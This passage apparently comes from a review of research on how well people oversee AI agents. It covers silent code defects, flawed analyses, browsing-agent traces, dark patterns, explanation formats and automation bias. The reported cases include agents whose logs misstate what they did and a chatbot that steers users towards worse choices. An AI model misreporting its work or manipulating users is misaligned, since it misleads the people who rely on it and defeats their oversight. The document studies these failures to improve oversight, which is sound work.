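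The main experiment had 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, who all knew at least some Python. Each completed six short tasks in two rounds of three. For each task, they asked the agent to write code and submitted it when they were satisfied. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task. In another, it had a silent defect: it was wrong but passed the automatic checks. In the third, the defect was visible because the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. The researchers warned participants at the start that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

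People readily noticed visible failures, but silent defects were much harder to notice. In one example, the task was to add up each member's charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds too. A participant could rerun the supplied example or ask the agent to check its work, but these generic checks, which could be used unchanged on any task, would not necessarily expose the defect. Testing a cancelled charge is relevant to the task but would not expose the defect, because the code handled cancellations correctly. A diagnostic check would be to enter a £50 charge and a £50 refund, since the total should be zero but the faulty code gives £50.

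### Where the checks failed

Dissanayake and colleagues had usable results for 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect, and traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | Cases (of 71) | Share of those at the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 | 92% |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 40 | 62% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
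| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Repaired it | 26 | 87% |

Participants repaired two more defects by inspecting or editing the code without a targeted test, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. Someone who succeeds at each of four steps 80% of the time would repair about the same share (41%), but participants failed far more often at choosing what to check than at any other step. Hardly anyone skipped checking altogether, but 23 attempts never got beyond generic checks. People who thought of a relevant risk usually found the defect and repaired it.

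Participants' own explanations are consistent with this. One ran the available tests, saw them pass and assumed that the solution was correct. Another mostly copied the instructions into the chat and asked the agent to handle unusual cases. A third noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, tested this, and saw the code fail. But in five attempts, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect and did not understand what the evidence meant.

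Asking an AI system to choose the tests may not solve the problem, because language models can share the habit that Wason found in students. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a version of his task in *Failing to Falsify*, and the models often chose tests that fitted their current guess. Instructions borrowed from research on people, such as trying the opposite of the last example, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer, more capable models may well choose better tests, but a user who asks for tests still has to understand what they covered.

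### Skill, confidence and a second attempt

More skilled programmers repaired more of the silent defects. Beginners repaired 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though these figures are imprecise because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How often people delegated work to AI agents had no detectable link with how well they caught an agent's mistakes, which suggests that operators may not become good auditors just by using the product for a few months.

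Participants also often failed without realizing it. In 34 of 43 unsuccessful attempts (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Of the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, 10 rated their thoroughness higher for the one they caught. Participants could apparently tell when they had been more careful than usual, even though they couldn't judge whether they had been careful enough. Successful attempts also took nearly twice as long as unsuccessful ones (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect.

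The choice of defect mattered even more than skill. Participants caught the refund error in 9 of 12 attempts. In another task, the code wrongly merged two classes when one ended exactly when the next began, and participants caught that in only 1 of 12 attempts. The refund error may have been easier to catch because most people know what a refund should do to a bill, while few think about back-to-back bookings. A dental practice manager deals with such bookings every day, and that knowledge might make up for some of what she lacks in programming, but the experiment did not test this. Participants also had a written list of requirements to check against, whereas she may have to work out the requirements herself.

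Participants repaired 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions did. They were no more likely to make extra checks, which were part of more than 91% of attempts in both rounds. More of the checks were relevant, and participants better understood what they saw, but only the gains in recognising and repairing defects were statistically clear. One participant, who had been sure of all three solutions, began looking for traps after learning that one had failed. These results suggest that feedback on planted faults could help train operators. However, the study gives no false alarm rate for the correct code, so participants may also have become more suspicious of code that had nothing wrong with it.

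It is also uncertain how long the extra care would last. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants repaired it in 12 of 24 attempts. When one correct task came in between, they repaired it in only 1 of 11. Those 11 attempts came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, the extra care may fade quickly when an agent works well most of the time. For example, a manager who catches a bad booking on Monday may check Tuesday's bookings closely, find nothing wrong, and be skimming again by the end of the week.

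## Do people find faults in an agent's finished work, and does the way it is shown help?

People often fail to find faults in finished work, even when they know the subject, and most attempts to help them with a better display have had modest results. A manager who reads through last week's bookings does not have to invent a test. That should help, because participants in the coding experiment failed most often at choosing what to check. But she still has to find the parts of the record that matter and see what is wrong with them.

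### Ten marketing professionals and eight flawed analyses

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested ten people who resemble a business owner reading an agent's report. They worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least once a month, but had never worked in programming or data science. Each participant judged eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from an imaginary television company. An AI system running on Llama 3.1, now an old model, wrote and ran the code for each one, then described its methods and results in plain English. Participants never saw the code, but the researchers corrected the descriptions where necessary to match it.

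Participants had good reason to look for faults. Each task carried a highlighted warning that the AI system often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. Participants had to restate the system's methods in their own words before listing shortcomings. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in basic pay. Every analysis contained at least one flaw that the researchers had identified.

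Even so, participants did not find any flaw consistently. Only one person spotted many of the flaws, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad business decision.

Several of the missed flaws required no technical knowledge. One analysis tried to explain sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, and most of these marketing professionals did not object. Another was supposed to find the settings that would maximise sales, but it considered only values within the company's past range. It could never have recommended spending more on advertising than the company had already spent, and nobody noticed. (It also calculated an ideal level for a competitor's online advertising, which the company does not control.)

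Participants listed 79 flaws between them, and 72% of these involved technical content, so jargon was not the main obstacle. They could criticise a statistical method, but they did so unreliably and sometimes wrongly. One manager thought the system should have set aside more data for testing its model than for building it, which is the reverse of normal practice. Because every analysis had a flaw, the study cannot show how often participants would have rejected a sound one.

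### Why omissions are harder to find than errors

Participants noticed explicit errors more often than missing elements. In one task, the system had to add variables that might help predict sales, and nobody named one that it should have added but didn't.

Omissions are harder to notice than errors on the page because readers have to compare the work with their own idea of what it should contain. A marketing manager who knows that holidays affect sales may not think of them while reading a fluent paragraph about something else. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also found that omissions were the hardest errors to detect in flawed chains of reasoning, and suggests that readers assume a missing step was too obvious to mention. People who agreed with a conclusion tended to find fewer errors in the reasoning behind it.

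A dental practice manager could have the same trouble with a daily summary. It might list 30 correct bookings and leave out the patient with the swollen cheek, whom the agent told to ring back in the morning. She could read every line carefully and find nothing wrong. She would have to compare the summary with the incoming messages to discover the missing patient.

### Clearer steps and listed alternatives

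Virk and Liu suspected that readers overlooked the system's decisions because the decisions were buried in paragraphs, or accepted them because no alternatives came to mind. In a second survey, 18 new participants each read four analyses set out as separate steps and four that also listed two alternatives for every step.

The clearer layout substantially improved the detection of only one flaw. The system had to estimate how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000. Five of the ten people in the first survey noticed this. With the steps shown separately, 8 of 9 did, but with alternatives shown as well, only 4 of 9 did. These groups are so small that a gap as large as the one between 5 of 10 and 8 of 9 would arise about 14% of the time even if the layout made no difference.

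Alternatives had mixed effects on the other tasks. On four of the eight, people who saw them listed the most flaws by a wide margin, even though the alternatives did not point directly to those flaws. On three tasks, people found more flaws when they saw only the steps. In one of those, the system reported the quality of its sales forecast as an error score of about 134 million, and an alternative was to use a measure that runs from 0% to 100%. Virk and Liu treat these results as early evidence that alternatives may encourage people to think harder in general, but that technical ones can overwhelm them.

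### What people miss in an agent's trace

A web-browsing agent can leave a much longer record than a written analysis. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a browser agent from Microsoft Research. Its trace contains a plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents, so they were probably better prepared than most non-expert operators.

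In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets for four visits a year. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

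Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. Another, ordering a pizza, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, although the browser showed only two. A trace includes the agent's own account of its work, so it can repeat the agent's mistakes.

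### When the meaning of "correct" changes

The aquarium charged different prices on different days. Three participants noticed this, and each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. One participant asked for all of a website's tuna appetisers, received five of the six and called that "probably good enough". Others changed their requests when they saw the results, for example by adding dishes after reading the menu.

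Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted their marking to follow these changes. Such changes make a hit rate harder to calculate, because the calculation requires a fixed list of faulty outputs. An operator has a similar problem when she decides what counts as a good booking only as she reads. If the agent regularly leaves ten minutes between appointments, she may come to see that as normal, even though she would have asked for fifteen beforehand. But some changes of mind are reasonable, since she may learn what she wants only by seeing what the agent can do.

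### Flowchart, citation and specification

In their second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays and asked people to judge whether the agent's answer to a finished task was correct. People could still view the full trace.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. For the aquarium task, the actions might be opening the website, finding the pass price, finding the ticket price and doing the sum. The citation display gave a short written justification with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.

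The specification display showed little about the order of events and had two lists. The first listed requirements for a correct answer, such as using prices for two adults and two children, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. The second listed assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family did not want to bring guests.

| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per task |
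|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best but took the longest, and participants using it returned to the full trace more often. They liked seeing what the agent had assumed, and one valued seeing what it had failed to find.

The ranking is only suggestive. Each display had its own three tasks, so the specification may have had the easier tasks. There were also only 23 judgements of wrong answers for each display, so the percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements. The researchers made all the displays by hand, and software that produced them automatically might make mistakes.

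### Why a reasonable-looking process misleads

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The steps often were logical, but the agent had carried one of them out incorrectly. A flowchart of the aquarium task looks the same whether the agent read the youth price on the website or made it up.

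A sensible plan is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose that 20% of an agent's answers are wrong, and a sensible-looking plan accompanies 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Seeing such a plan should lower a reader's estimate of the chance of an error only from 20% to about 19%. But participants found it hard to do without seeing the process. Some felt lost when a display separated the evidence from the order of events, and several found real errors by noticing a missing step.

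*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied plans on a much larger scale, with 248 crowd workers. They used an agent that planned and then carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as booking flights and making payments. Three of the plans were flawed. One combined two actions in a single step, and the agent then missed one of the transactions. Some participants could edit the plan, some could step in while the agent was working, some could do both and the rest could do neither.

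People who could not edit the plans could not tell good ones from bad ones. On average, about 13% of them distrusted a flawed plan and about 13% distrusted a sound one. Letting participants edit the plans did not solve this. It raised the worst plan's average quality score from 2.0 to about 2.4 out of 5, but lowered the scores of three perfect plans to between 4.3 and 4.8.

Intervening while the agent worked clearly helped on one task, where the plan was sound but the agent tended to choose a travel itinerary that did not match the request. The agent succeeded about 5% of the time when it carried out the plan alone and about 22% when people could intervene. It ran on GPT-3.5, and current agents write much better plans. If most plans are now good, people can tell even less from a good-looking plan about whether the agent carried it out correctly.

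### Faster decisions and misplaced confidence

In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether each requirement was met, unknown or contradicted, and clicking the mark took the reader to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Two answers in each set were wrong.

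Accuracy barely changed, from 73% with the ordinary trace to 77% with the new display. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. The small gain came entirely from participants rejecting fewer right answers, after they had rejected two with the ordinary trace.

Participants took an average of 230 seconds to find an error with the new display, compared with 271 seconds before. When they missed an error, however, they were more confident in their mistaken judgement (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 before). With so few people, the time saving could be due to chance, and the evidence for the rise in confidence is only slightly stronger.

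The green ticks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers ticked a requirement even when the trace wrongly showed it as met, because software that relied on the trace would have done the same. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and could miss an error elsewhere. Some redid the whole task in a browser, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

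Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, as it was in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. A new display could make a manager feel more certain about last week's bookings without helping her find more of the mistakes.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which combines users' accounts of agent failures with a user study, also argues that showing people a trace does not ensure effective oversight. It suggests grouping an agent's actions by goals and sub-goals instead of listing them in order. This would tie each action to what the user asked for, much as the specification does, but the paper presents it as an untested design idea.

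### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Watching an agent work might reveal problems that a later summary would leave out. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this on 16 imitation websites. Each contained one dark pattern, a design that steers visitors into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data.

The researchers first tested several agents on their own. The best was OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, which avoided the manipulation on 11 sites and paused to ask the user on the other five. In the second phase, 22 people each completed eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of the agent doing the other eight. They could pause a recording, let it play on to signal approval, or skip the task to signal disagreement.

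| Websites | People alone | Agent alone | People supervising the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 sites where the agent avoided the manipulation | 90% avoided it | Avoided it on all 11 | 98% avoided it |
| 5 sites where the agent paused to ask | 33% avoided it | Left the decision to the user | 54% avoided it |
| All 16 sites | 72% avoided it | Avoided it on 11, asked on 5 | 85% avoided it |

The percentages are averages of the published rates for each site. On the 11 sites that the agent could handle alone, human supervision could not improve the result, and on two of them the combined result was slightly worse than the agent's own. On the other five, people did better when supervising than when working alone, but still failed nearly half the time. The avoidance rate rose from 33% to 80% with the pre-ticked box, but fell from 40% to 25% on a site that made optional registration look compulsory.

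Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped on 14 of the 16 sites, but their figures show improvement on 10. On four others, people avoided the manipulation every time, with or without the agent, and on the remaining two they did worse when supervising.

Even the real gains may overstate how well people recognised manipulation. Participants often ended a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Ending the task protected them whether or not they had spotted the dark pattern. Every site was manipulative, so someone who skipped every task would have had a perfect score, and the study could not measure how often such a cautious person would have stopped a harmless task.

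Supervision also narrowed people's attention. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks in which they supervised the agent and 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and eight described switching between its written plan and its actions on the screen. Similarly, a practice manager who reviews one booking at a time may see that the chosen slot is free but miss an earlier one, opened by a cancellation, that would have suited the patient better.

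Participants saw recordings of a 2025 agent and could not take control of it. Products that stop and ask for permission give the user a clearer moment to intervene, but people may not use it well.

### Do explanations help?

A system can explain why its answer is right instead of showing its steps. The explanation matters most when the reader cannot check the answer herself, as when the dental manager reads the agent's advice about painkillers.

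In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw either the answers alone or the answers with one type of explanation.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
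|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

One-sided arguments made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Participants also rated these arguments the most helpful, so a designer who asks users which explanation they like could make the wrong choice. The reasoning trace helped people accept right answers but not catch wrong ones.

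Showing arguments for and against gave the best result on wrong answers, but the improvement over showing no explanation was only about seven in every hundred wrong answers, which could easily be due to chance. Palod and colleagues say this was the only format that improved how people handled both right and wrong answers, but their own figures show that the summary also did, by a smaller amount.

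*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared explanations with other aids for checking AI answers, including the source document. When a language model explained the answers, people accepted them more often and had more trust in the system that produced them. They did not trust the explanation itself any more than the source document. The paper suggests that some participants avoided the effort of checking when an answer combined several pieces of information.

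### Evidence that people can handle

A display can also take readers to the source so that they can check it. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) first examined 96 records of agents browsing the web. The agents took about 12 steps per task on average, but only about three contained evidence needed to check the answer. The rest were scrolling, failed attempts and dead ends.

Their tool picks out the pages an agent relied on and opens them as working web pages, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. If the agent searched for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can see the wrong location and correct it on the page. An ordinary link might open the page without those settings, leaving the user to reconstruct the search.

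Fourteen people, half of them from computing or engineering, tried eight tasks. They spent 130 seconds on a correctly completed task with the tool and 168 seconds with ordinary source links, and reported less effort with the tool. When the agent's answer was wrong, they submitted the right answer 68% of the time with the tool and 61% with the links. Overall accuracy was 82% with the tool and 75% with the links, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a separate test, the tool missed about 14% of the relevant pages, and a user may be unable to tell when one is missing.

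*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer improvement. In the study, 125 undergraduates checked solutions to school maths problems. Some students read plain text, while others stepped through the solution as highlighted text, simple code or a diagram. Accuracy was 73.5% with plain text and between 80.6% and 85.6% with the interactive displays.

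These scores should be read cautiously, because nine of every ten solutions contained an error and a student who rejected them all would have scored 90%. But the students also had to identify the faulty step, which is hard to guess. They found it 66% of the time with plain text and between 79% and 85% of the time with the interactive displays, so the improvement was probably real.

### Which changes improved accuracy?

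The table compares each new display with the plainer version that researchers tested it against. A fault counts as caught if the participant flagged it, but Zhang and colleagues also required participants to give the right answer, and Zhou and colleagues required them to identify the faulty step.

| Change to the display | Faults caught | Sound work wrongly rejected | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps (Virk and Liu) | 50% → 89% for one simple flaw, little change for others | Not measured | Not compared |
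| Specification linked to the trace (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 54% → 54% | 8% → 0% | Errors found about 15% faster |
| Working evidence pages (Zhang and colleagues) | 61% → 68%, not a clear difference | 11% → 4% | About 22% faster |
| Interactive maths solutions (Zhou and colleagues) | 66% → 79–85% | Barely tested | No clear difference |
| Arguments for and against (Palod and colleagues) | 46% → 53%, not a clear difference | 40% → 32% | Not compared |

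Only the interactive maths solutions clearly improved accuracy, though separate steps may have helped people find one obvious flaw. The evidence pages mainly saved time and effort. The linked specification may have saved time too, but it made people more confident when they missed errors. One-sided explanations made people more willing to accept whatever they read.

The kind of task may explain much of the difference. A school maths problem and its solution fit on one screen, and an undergraduate knows enough to check every step, so a clearer layout can show her everything she needs to find the error. A web agent's mistake may depend on a page it never opened or a price it never found, and rearranging the trace does not add that missing information. Putting the patient's message beside the booking could make it much easier for the dental manager to see that "swollen cheek" does not belong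 with "routine check-up, Thursday", but it would not help her find a patient whose message never reached the booking list.

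## Why do people accept wrong output from a system they know can err?

The marketing professionals in Virk and Liu's experiment overlooked simple flaws even though every task included a warning that the AI system often made mistakes. Automation bias, or giving a machine's output too much credit, may be part of the reason.

### Following bad advice and missing what nobody flagged

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that search software for security flaws, describes two errors that automation bias produces. An error of commission is following bad advice, as the practice manager would if she approved Thursday's check-up for the patient with the swollen cheek. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. If the agent marks some messages as urgent, she may stop reading the rest and miss an unmarked emergency. According to the *International AI Safety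 Report 2026*, people made both errors with older automated systems without AI, for example in aviation.

Accepting a mistake does not prove that someone has this bias. A manager who knows nothing about painkillers might approve a wrong dose, but she would also have got the dose wrong on her own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only the cases where wrong advice overturned a person's correct first judgement.

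Heavy workload may be one reason, but the evidence is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that most research links automation bias to doing several tasks at once, but that it also occurs when people have only one task. Time pressure has had different effects in different experiments. How hard the output is to check may matter more.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit. Stanford HAI's summary of the results, *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), reports that people accepted fewer wrong answers when checking was easier than doing the task themselves, and when a correct answer earned them more. The practice manager can compare a booking with the calendar in seconds, but she may have to interrupt a dentist to check advice about painkillers.

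People also become less careful with a system that has been reliable. Zhang found, in a thesis on AI support for decisions, that lay users relied too much on AI recommendations, particularly when decisions were hard and after repeated use. A month of good check-up bookings could therefore leave the manager less alert when the first emergency arrives.

Many experiments may overstate the problem, because participants had little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of those nine used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks that matched their work. The experts differed from the crowd workers in both knowledge and motivation,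 so it is unclear from this comparison which one protected them.

### When deferring is sensible

Suppose the manager would handle 70 of 100 messages correctly on her own, the agent handles 90 correctly, and her mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. The table shows how many messages are handled correctly under different habits of accepting or overruling the agent, assuming that whenever she overrules a wrong decision, she replaces it with the right one.

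| What the manager does | Correct where the agent is right (90 messages) | Correct where the agent is wrong (10 messages) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides everything alone | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Catches half the errors, wrongly overrules 10% of sound decisions | 81 | 5 | 86 |
| Catches half the errors, wrongly overrules 2% of sound decisions | 88 | 5 | 93 |

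By accepting everything, the operator gets 27 messages right that she would have got wrong on her own, and 7 wrong that she would have got right. Her accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, though she catches none of the agent's errors. So an experiment that shows only that people did better with an AI system doesn't show that they could supervise it.

In the third row, she catches half the errors, but the practice still ends up with fewer correct decisions than if she had not checked the agent's work. When the agent is right 90% of the time, her checking improves the results only if her hit rate is more than nine times her false alarm rate. If the agent were right 99% of the time, her hit rate would have to be more than 99 times her false alarm rate.

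Checking can still be worthwhile for two reasons. A missed emergency is much worse than a false alarm, and a count of correct decisions ignores that difference. She can also pass a doubtful case to a dentist instead of overruling the agent herself, so a false alarm takes a few minutes rather than causing a wrong decision.

Reasonable trust matches how reliable the system is, and *Trusting the Tool* calls this calibrated trust. If the agent nearly always gets routine check-ups right, an operator can sensibly approve them at a glance. But an operator who reads that a patient has trouble swallowing and still approves the check-up because the agent is usually right is showing automation bias.

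### Questioning a model that is right three times in four

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can question a model well enough to improve on its answers. They recruited 192 people in the UK through a website for paid online studies. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model was a version of GPT-3.5, now long out of date. When the researchers asked it each participant's four questions directly, it got exactly three right. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

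Participants answered each question alone, then questioned the model and answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. They could not look anything up. Their instructions included tactics such as asking for specific facts, asking for reasons, and restarting the conversation to see whether the answer changed.

Participants were right 55% of the time on their own, barely better than chance, and 71% of the time after talking to the model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done even better by copying its answers.

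The model got one question wrong for each participant, 192 in all, and participants ended with the right answer on 72 of these (37.5%). In 20 of the 72, the model happened to support the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, about a fifth of the 192, participants questioned the model skilfully enough to catch it in contradictions, work out the answer by probing it in different ways, or both. The remaining 12 included slips, one case of prior knowledge and several in which the participant learned nothing useful.

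It also had a drawback, since the published averages imply that participants were right on only about 82% of the questions that the model got right. When a model is wrong a quarter of the time, a person does better than simply copying it only if their hit rate is more than three times their false alarm rate. Here the false alarm rate was about 18%, so the hit rate had to exceed about 54%, and it was only 37.5%.

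Recchia and colleagues also doubt that looking for contradictions will keep working, because a model that is consistently wrong doesn't contradict itself. The practice manager would face this problem if the agent gave the same wrong advice about painkillers however she phrased the question.

### Twenty minutes of research

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and let them search the web. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions on similar topics over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. For each question, participants recorded a first impression, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, and then researched it for about 20 minutes without AI help. Three-quarters of the model's answers were right. Half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

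Those with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%. A separate group of ten people, who searched the web without seeing the model's answers, also scored 73%. Two of the ten got almost 90% of the questions right, more than anyone among the 106, though two others did little better than chance. These results suggest that some people can do well unaided, but a group of ten is too small to show that people are better off without AI.

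On average, participants were more confident in the model's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it.

Some of that reassurance is reasonable. Suppose an answer has a 25% chance of being wrong, and a wrong answer contains one false claim among five. If someone checks one claim at random and it holds up, the chance that the answer is wrong falls only to about 21%. Good research will therefore sometimes leave people surer of a wrong answer. Over many wrong answers, though, their confidence should fall on average, unless the websites are misleading. Their confidence rose instead, which suggests they gave the supporting evidence too much weight. A manager who confirms four true sentences in the agent's reply about painkillers could easily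 make the same mistake and approve the fifth, which gives the wrong dose.

### Do longer conversations make people less accurate?

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped, but Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found little sign that it had on factual questions.

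Across 399 of these conversations, people took an average of 4.5 turns when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People who took more than one turn were less likely to be right, and so were people who restarted the conversation. Questions about a long written passage showed no such pattern.

Hard questions probably led to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, so the link between the two does not show that talking to the model made people less accurate. People who already knew the answer could also finish quickly. But long conversations may have reduced accuracy by exposing people to more plausible arguments for a wrong answer. Only an experiment that set the number of turns at random could separate these explanations. In the newer experiment with 192 people, short conversations did not predict better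 answers.

Recchia and colleagues favour the simple explanation that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose someone knows 30 answers out of 100, and the model is 65% accurate both on those questions and on the other 70. If she uses her own 30 answers and copies the model's other 70, she would score about 75 without judging any of the model's arguments. Her advantage over the model disappears once it correctly answers every question she can. The practice manager has some protection because she knows things a model can't learn from the internet, such as that one of her dentists has stopped doing extractions.

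### Arguments for both sides, and money

In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they questioned it. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But they were clearly more accurate than the others on the questions the model got wrong. The experiment by Palod and colleagues found tentative evidence of the same benefit.

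The arguments added reading and made people less sure of a model that was usually right, so the probabilities they gave were less accurate. Their average error was about 14% higher on a standard measure. That may be acceptable to an auditor, whose purpose is to find errors, but someone who uses the agent all day might not want to read an argument against every booking.

Money had little effect in either experiment, though neither tested it well. In the first, half the participants knew they could earn £6 if a model imitating their questioning became at least ten percentage points more accurate. The offer made no detectable difference, and nobody earned the money. In the second, the last 39 freelancers received $15 for every correct answer, which would have come to about $500 each. They scored 74% to 75%, much like the earlier participants, and still grew more confident in wrong answers. But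 the researchers changed other instructions at the same time and did not assign the payment at random.

Stanford HAI reports that higher pay reduced overreliance in tasks where people could check the answer with enough effort. Pay may help when checking takes effort but do little when it requires knowledge people don't have. A manager already has plenty at stake if the agent sends a patient home with an infection, but she still can't catch the mistake if she doesn't know how to recognise an infection.

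### Warnings

The wording of a warning can affect whether people accept an AI system's errors. In the first of three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue, judging 60 pictures with the help of a biased AI system and then 25 alone. Some were told that the system was 20% wrong and others that it was 80% correct. Although the two statements mean the same, those told about errors followed fewer wrong suggestions. They also picked up less of the system's bias, which people can carry into decisions they later make alone.

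A general warning that AI systems can make mistakes also reduced the bias people picked up. Such a warning takes almost no effort to add, but it did not remove the harm. In the third experiment, with 243 people, those who had the AI system's help made more errors than those who worked without it.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings inside a conversation. A chatbot tried to steer 150 people towards particular choices, such as a more expensive hotel with worse ratings. Without a warning, people followed its recommendations 71.7% of the time. When a dismissible warning appeared at the relevant moment, the figure fell to 53.7%. With a briefing beforehand, it was about 60%, but that drop could be due to chance.

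Hardly anyone recognised the manipulation, with or without a warning, and 80% of participants flagged none of it. The warning in the conversation changed what people chose but did not help them identify the manipulation. Such a warning might stop a manager from acting on a bad reply without showing her what to report to the vendor. The experiment measured only how often people followed manipulative recommendations, so it does not show whether the warnings would also have put them off good advice.

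### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept a suggestion, for example by asking them to decide for themselves first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists or pause to consider another diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) is the best-known test with AI advice. In it, 199 crowd workers looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI system suggested the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people worked without it, and others saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. In the forcing designs, people had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

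| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Accuracy fell from 49% without AI advice to 8% with it on the same questions, which is strong evidence of automation bias. Forcing recovered a little under half of that loss but did not improve overall accuracy. It made people warier of good suggestions as well as bad ones. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it.

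Participants also found the forcing designs more complicated. The designs mostly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people reviewing AI suggestions, similarly found that attitudes to AI predicted success better than demographic factors did. A practice might therefore get better checking from a sceptical receptionist than from the most senior person available.

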